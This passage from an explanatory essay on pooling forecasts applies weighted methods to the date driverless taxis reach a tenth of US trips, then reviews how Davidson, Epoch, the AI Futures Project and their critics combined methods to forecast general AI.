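The trend gets 30% of the weight because it uses direct measurements of the quantity being forecast. The diffusion curve gets 20% because it adds a ceiling but repeats much of the trend. Uber's growth gets 20% because it is the history of a single, very successful company. Known timelines get 30% because they are the only method that draws on several technologies and doesn't depend on Waymo's recent growth. The trend and the diffusion curve, which are both based on Waymo's figures, therefore get half of the weight.

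Each set of three waiting times determines a lognormal curve. The spreads are 0.54 for the trend, 0.53 for the analogue, 0.46 for the diffusion curve and 0.75 for known timelines. All the dates in the table assume that the event eventually happens.

| Method | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 | 30% |
| Uber's growth | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 | 20% |
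| Diffusion curve | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 | 20% |
| Known timelines | 2031 | 2037 | 2055 | 30% |
| Linear pool | 2030 | 2034 | 2044 | |
| Quantile averaging | 2030 | 2035 | 2044 | |

For the end of 2035, which is 9.1 years away, the linear pool gives

0.3 × 73.6% + 0.2 × 62.2% + 0.2 × 74.6% + 0.3 × 39.9% ≈ 61%.

Quantile averaging gives a median of 0.3 × 6.45 + 0.2 × 7.7 + 0.2 × 6.7 + 0.3 × 11 ≈ 8.1 years, or the start of 2035. The linear pool's median is mid-2034. The choice of rule matters much less here than in the earlier example with two separate peaks, because these four curves overlap heavily.

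The event may also never happen. Riders might buy their own self-driving cars instead of hailing them, or states might withdraw permits after a series of serious accidents. A 10% chance of "never" seems reasonable, though no count of past cases supports it. Including this chance lowers the 61% to 55% and moves the linear pool's median to early 2035.

### Adjusting for freeways and factories

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It also recalled its whole fleet. Federal regulators are investigating how its cars behave around school buses, and a separate crash in which one struck a child, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo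 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The trend already includes one such interruption. Waymo halted freeway rides for more than two months from the spring, and its weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, by Hubbard's calculation, before rebounding in September. Losing 9% of rides sets growth back about three months at the central rate, while the new ban would set it back a year if it stopped growth for that long. A six-month delay is a compromise between the two. It applies to the three methods that start from today's share, but not to known timelines, which already include the usual trouble new technologies have with regulators.

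The second adjustment applies only to the Uber analogue. Uber's drivers brought their own cars, but a robotaxi company has to buy its fleet and wait for a factory to build it. The analogue's date therefore moves another year and a half later, which is a guess at how long a carmaker needs to start producing in volume. Waymo's past growth doesn't need this adjustment because it already reflects how quickly the company could get cars, and the empty miles suggest that it had more cars than it needed this summer.

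| Probability that the event has happened by the end of | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 2030 | 12% | 8% |
| 2032 | 31% | 25% |
| 2035 | 55% | 50% |
| 2040 | 75% | 73% |
| 2050 | 86% | 85% |

The median moves from early 2035 to the end of that year. There is about a two-in-three chance that driverless taxis first carry a tenth of trips during the 2030s.

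### How far the answer depends on each choice

Removing one method at a time, and rescaling the other weights, changes the median less than the uncertainty within any single method might suggest.

| Method removed | Median |
|---|---|
| None | End of 2035 |
| Trend | Late 2036 |
| Diffusion curve | Mid-2036 |
| Uber's growth | Mid-2035 |
| Known timelines | Spring 2035 |
| Trend and diffusion curve together | Start of 2038 |

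The size of the whole market is the most important input that several methods share. Wells Fargo's forecast equates 10% of trips in 2030 with 465 million rides, so it assumes a market of about 4.7 billion trips, while S&P's projection implies about 6.1 billion. If Wells Fargo is right about the market's size, the trend's median comes almost a year earlier. The number of driverless rides today matters less, because any figure in FutureSearch's range for Waymo moves the trend's median by at most about four months.

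Few of the inputs are independent measurements. California's regulator collects Waymo's ride counts, Massachusetts publishes its own ride counts, and the recall filing gives the fleet size. Waymo's national figures are rounded company announcements, and the size of the US market is S&P's estimate. The rest are judgements: the 650,000 driverless rides a week, the central growth rate, the ceilings and their probabilities, the use of 1987 as the starting point, the weights, both delays and the 10% chance of "never". Someone else could reasonably choose differently and get a date in 2033 or 2038.

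The most useful observation over the next two years will be the number of paid driverless rides a week at the end of 2028. The trend implies about 1.2 million at its slow rate, 1.8 million at its central rate and 4.1 million at its fast rate. If the number is 4.1 million, the share would already be 4% and a date around 2030 would look likely. If it is 1.2 million, the trend would put the date at the end of the 2030s, and the forecast should give more weight to the low ceilings. The location of the new rides also matters, because growth in California alone cannot bring the national share to 10%.

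## How published forecasts of advanced AI combined several methods

Forecasters of general AI first have to decide what to measure, and the dates they forecast depend heavily on that decision. A forecast of driverless taxis can start from their present share of trips, but general AI has no such share.

### Davidson's four reference classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person hears only how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has yet built general AI. Davidson asks what odds of general AI they should give in 2021. By general AI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

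Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But its generous starting assumption also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of success within ten years, which Davidson considers absurd. He keeps the rule's way of learning from failure and replaces its starting point. If the first year's chance is 1/*N* and *n* years have failed, the chance for the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

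The parameter *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A small *v* means the forecaster began with little idea of how hard the problem was and so learns a lot from each failure. Davidson mostly uses *v* = 1. The chance of success within *m* more years, after *n* failures, is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1). With *N* = 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance by the end of 2036 is 16/(64 + 16 + 299) ≈ 4.2%.

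Nearly everything depends on *N*, and Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
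| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant class. For the most relevant class, Davidson lists 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, which his cautious reading tries to correct for. He considered a weighted sum of the four classes but decided that a precise formula would not help, so he chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. The ends of that range give 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036, so the answer varies sixfold depending on his judgement.

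### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as an attempt, instead of each calendar year. He assumes that this total grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field and by about 11% in AI, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The formula then gives roughly 40/(159 + 40 + 299) ≈ 8%.

His third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. It gives 15%, because he expected computing to become cheaper and companies to spend more on it. The 15% is an average of four approaches, whose results range from 11% to 22%. Some of these approaches use estimates of the computation done by a person's brain up to age 30, or over the whole of evolution. Davidson admits that they depart from the spirit of a report meant to ignore how AI might work.

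To merge the versions, he gives each of the three ways of counting a starting weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that general AI is impossible. He also puts some weight on starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. He then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight away from the versions that made success by now likely. The result is an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

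This reweighting is much smaller than it would be under Laplace's rule. A version with a first-year chance of 1/300 gave an 82% chance of no success by 2020, so the failures were unsurprising. If that were the only version, the 10% probability assigned to "impossible" would rise to just 12%.

Davidson also tests how the estimate changes if general AI needs several separate breakthroughs. With two independent ones, the calendar-year estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. It rises rather than falls because he holds the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed. Needing two breakthroughs makes early success less likely, so more of the probability falls in later years, including the ones before 2036.

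The method deliberately ignores how good AI has become, which Davidson acknowledges may be the most important evidence. He intended the 8% as a starting point for further updating. Adding six more failures to the calendar-year version, one for each year since 2020, lowers the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, as if the systems of 2026 were no closer to general AI than those of 2020. Few forecasters today would accept that estimate without adjusting it.

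### Epoch's comparison of models

In 2023 the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the main attempts to forecast transformative or general AI. The inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view ones. The best-known inside-view model was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called "bio anchors". It estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Epoch gives the report's median as 2052. Davidson's outside-view model had a median later than 2100. Forecasts based on judgement were closer to the inside-view models and often earlier. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043.

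Epoch's staff also divided the forecasts into model-based and judgement-based ones, and weighted them. That division is sensible, because a judgement made after reading a model isn't separate evidence for that model.

The choice of weights matters a lot when pooling Cotra's and Davidson's curves. Cotra's gives a 50% probability by 2052 and Davidson's gives between 8% and 20%, so a linear pool with equal weights gives between 29% and 35%, and its median falls well after Cotra's. The two curves are also for different events, since Cotra forecast AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution and Davidson forecast AI that matches people at cognitive tasks.

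With later data, the inside-view models predict earlier dates. After the 2021 report, Davidson built one that added the effect of AI on AI research to an approach like Cotra's, and it predicted general AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the new data. Epoch's own later model, GATE, gives 2034.

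### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its December 2025 model replaced the one behind that scenario.

The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The model starts from METR's time horizons and the authors' guess at how long a horizon an automated coder would need. It converts that horizon into effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and projects when a company will have that much.

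The projection can depart from a straight line for three reasons. Growth in chips, money and researchers may slow. AI may speed up AI research before it can do all the coding. And horizons may grow faster than exponentially, which the forecasters expect because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The model runs many simulations with different values for these inputs, and many of those values are the forecasters' guesses.

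With Lifland's inputs, the model's median was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That is a chance of about 11% a year between the first two dates and 3% a year afterwards. This is coherent if the current approach probably either works within a few years or lacks something important. However, the long tail comes more from his adjustment than from the model, which reached 90% in 2062.

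Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. The model's forecast conflicted with this, and he mostly relied on the model. He kept its median but widened the range, leaving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no general AI even by 2050.

A date for superintelligence needs a second distribution, for the time from the automated coder to AI far better than the best people at almost everything. Lifland gave that step a 30% chance of taking less than a year and a 60% chance of taking less than three. This step is not independent of the first. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in AI's research judgement fed back on themselves at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* model. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. The authors had linked the inputs for coding and research ability,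 so an early start tends to go with a fast finish. (Kokotajlo was not sure the link is real, because a late start would leave more computing power in place.)

### What changed in April

The December model had moved the dates later, but the next revision, the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), moved them earlier. It put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The December post had already shown that the forecast depends heavily on this number. Kokotajlo's other inputs gave an automated coder in 2034 if horizons grow at an ordinary exponential rate, and in 2030 with a doubling time of about four months.

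In December, Kokotajlo had been reluctant to rely on the recent pace. He thought companies might have produced it by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training they could not keep expanding as quickly once it used most of their computing power. The April figure therefore rested partly on a judgement that the faster pace would last.

In the discussion under the update, the authors described evidence that might be more useful to them than METR's trend. They most wanted reliable measurements over time of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Another possibility was revenue, for example if AI coding looked likely to earn more than all software engineers combined.

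### Three anchors in August

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added both. Each of the three measures, or anchors, now gives its own estimate of the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and so its own date. The authors combine the three distributions in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. Each author chooses the weights, and uplift gets the most weight because they can say more clearly what uplift an automated coder would produce than what horizon or revenue it would have.

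The simplest version of the uplift method fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus one:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂( (threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1) ).

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The first row below uses these guesses, starting from mid-August 2026. The other rows change one guess at a time.

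| Inputs | Months to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most and is poorly measured. The figure of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it roughly as a lower bound because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who had an obvious reason to be enthusiastic. An earlier METR study also found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

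The growth rate is based on the same kind of survey. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling time of about two months. But the 1.25 is a median from a survey of 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a survey about a later model. Kokotajlo corrected for the later model being unusually good, which gave about 3.5 months, and then lengthened the figure to 5, partly because Lifland and another researcher sensed slower growth.

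For the revenue anchor, the authors assume that a leading company's annual revenue rises exponentially with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow soon, and their median for the current rate is 5 to 7 times a year. They then must guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

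Halstead and Lifland both adjusted their forecasts after merging the anchors. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes and limited data, though by less than he had for *AI 2027*.

### How independent the anchors are

All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident.

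METR's task times, staff surveys and company accounts are partly independent because they come from different sources. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, Anthropic's revenue figures will not contain the same error. Agreement between the measures is therefore some evidence against a fault in any one of them.

But horizons, uplift and revenue have all risen because the same companies have released better models. The three calculations differ only in how much effective compute they assume an automated coder needs. They use the same projections of how fast companies will get that compute, including the growth in chips and the effect of AI on research. If investors stop funding data centres in 2027, all three dates move later. If the errors correlate at 0.8, which is a guess, the three anchors provide about as much information as 1.15 independent methods.

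The same people also chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Extra confidence would be easier to justify if the inputs for one anchor had been chosen by people who had not seen the earlier forecasts.

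As a fourth check, Kokotajlo compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that reality was moving at about 75% of its speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his own date one month earlier as a result. A small change is suitable because the comparison reuses some of the same measures, including uplift.

### A forecast of the fastest case

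Since August the project's forecasts have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the authors assumed they wouldn't. Part of any change in the forecasts since April could therefore come from the clearer definition rather than from new views of the technology.

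Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the missing possibility back. Take Halstead's 60% by January 2030, and suppose there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would cut it to 30%. The unconditional estimate is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%.

The two slowdown figures are invented, but a forecaster needs some such figures before pooling these dates with forecasts that allow for every possible future, such as Metaculus's. The project has also published proposals for slowing AI down, so its authors are trying to prevent the world their forecast describes.

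On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, announcing in its title that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. The update followed METR's report on faster progress inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the forecast had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at a little under 50%.

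He also thought many forecasters were making changes they should have made months earlier, because METR had largely confirmed what the AI companies were already reporting. The project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November. Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign that a forecaster reacts too slowly, though three are too few to prove it. The case also shows that the three anchors share a weakness, because one discovery about the pace of progress is a reason to move all of them.

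### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's objection predates this model. In a December 2021 essay, he criticized forecasts based on the brain's computing power, especially Cotra's. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. A calculation with no real connection to the answer still produces a date, and its users can adjust the uncertain inputs until the date seems reasonable to them. He also cited an old joke that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report had done.

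Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued Cotra's work more for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. For a bound, it is enough that brute-force training on such a scale would probably work, even if the brain does not resemble an AI. A cleverer method could then only make AI arrive sooner.

The December 2025 post defends these forecasts differently, arguing that their record is surprisingly good. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds for 2028 since about 2001. Both dates now look far more plausible than they did then, but they were 30 and 27 years away when the two men chose them, which fits the joke. It counts in their favour that neither moved his date as the years passed. Hans Moravec, by contrast, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date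 to 2040 in 1999. Whether Kurzweil and Legg were right will remain unsettled until 2028 or 2029.

The criticism that forecasters fit their inputs to an expected date applies to more than the brain-based methods. Davidson openly used his sense of a reasonable answer to constrain his inputs, aiming for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements are adjusted until they fit each other. There is good reason to do this, because a starting assumption that gives a 91% chance of general AI by 1966 should be rejected. But once the expected answer has helped to choose the inputs, the result is partly a clearer statement of what the forecaster already believed, and only partly new evidence for it.

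In December, however, the model produced a later date than Kokotajlo expected, and he changed his mind. This is some evidence that an author can't always get the expected answer from a model.

### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Under this assumption, the time horizon reaches infinity at a fixed date, and titotal showed that the date hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start.

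If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *k* doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9*ᵏ*) months. Ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and no number of doublings can take more than 50. If today's AI were a thousand times worse than assumed, so that the threshold was twenty doublings away instead of ten, the forecast date would be only 11 months later. With ordinary exponential growth, it would be 50 months later. The date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on the present state of the technology, and titotal thought the authors had given too little reason for choosing that shape.

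The model also assumes that research speeds up as AI improves on the way to a superhuman coder. titotal argued that the assumed speed-ups did not fit the recent past.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some real mistakes, said they would fix them, and paid a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They still defend the faster-than-exponential curve with the argument about infinite horizons. That argument supports a bend in the curve at some point, but doesn't show whether the bend has begun or how sharp it is. The move to uplift as the main anchor answers the criticism better, because they expect uplift to grow closer to exponentially, which makes the forecast less dependent on the disputed shape of the curve.

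With median inputs, the December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model had predicted one in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had overestimated this effect because it ignored that each further improvement in AI software takes more effort than the last, and because a bug made the speed-ups from intermediate systems too large. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need each added roughly another year. The project says that the corrections to the model changed its authors' views more than the new data did.

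The authors' own forecasts differed from the model's date, though some readers confused the two. Lifland's median in 2025 was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found. He explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. Most of the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a median several years later when the distribution has a long tail. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct the same confusion in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after news reports described the December model as a dramatic retreat.

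By November 2026 the project's own forecasts had returned to 2027. If AI does take over AI research that year, the scenario's date will have been right, but the 2025 model will still be flawed. Its errors pushed the date earlier, and faster progress than the authors later expected would have offset them by coincidence.
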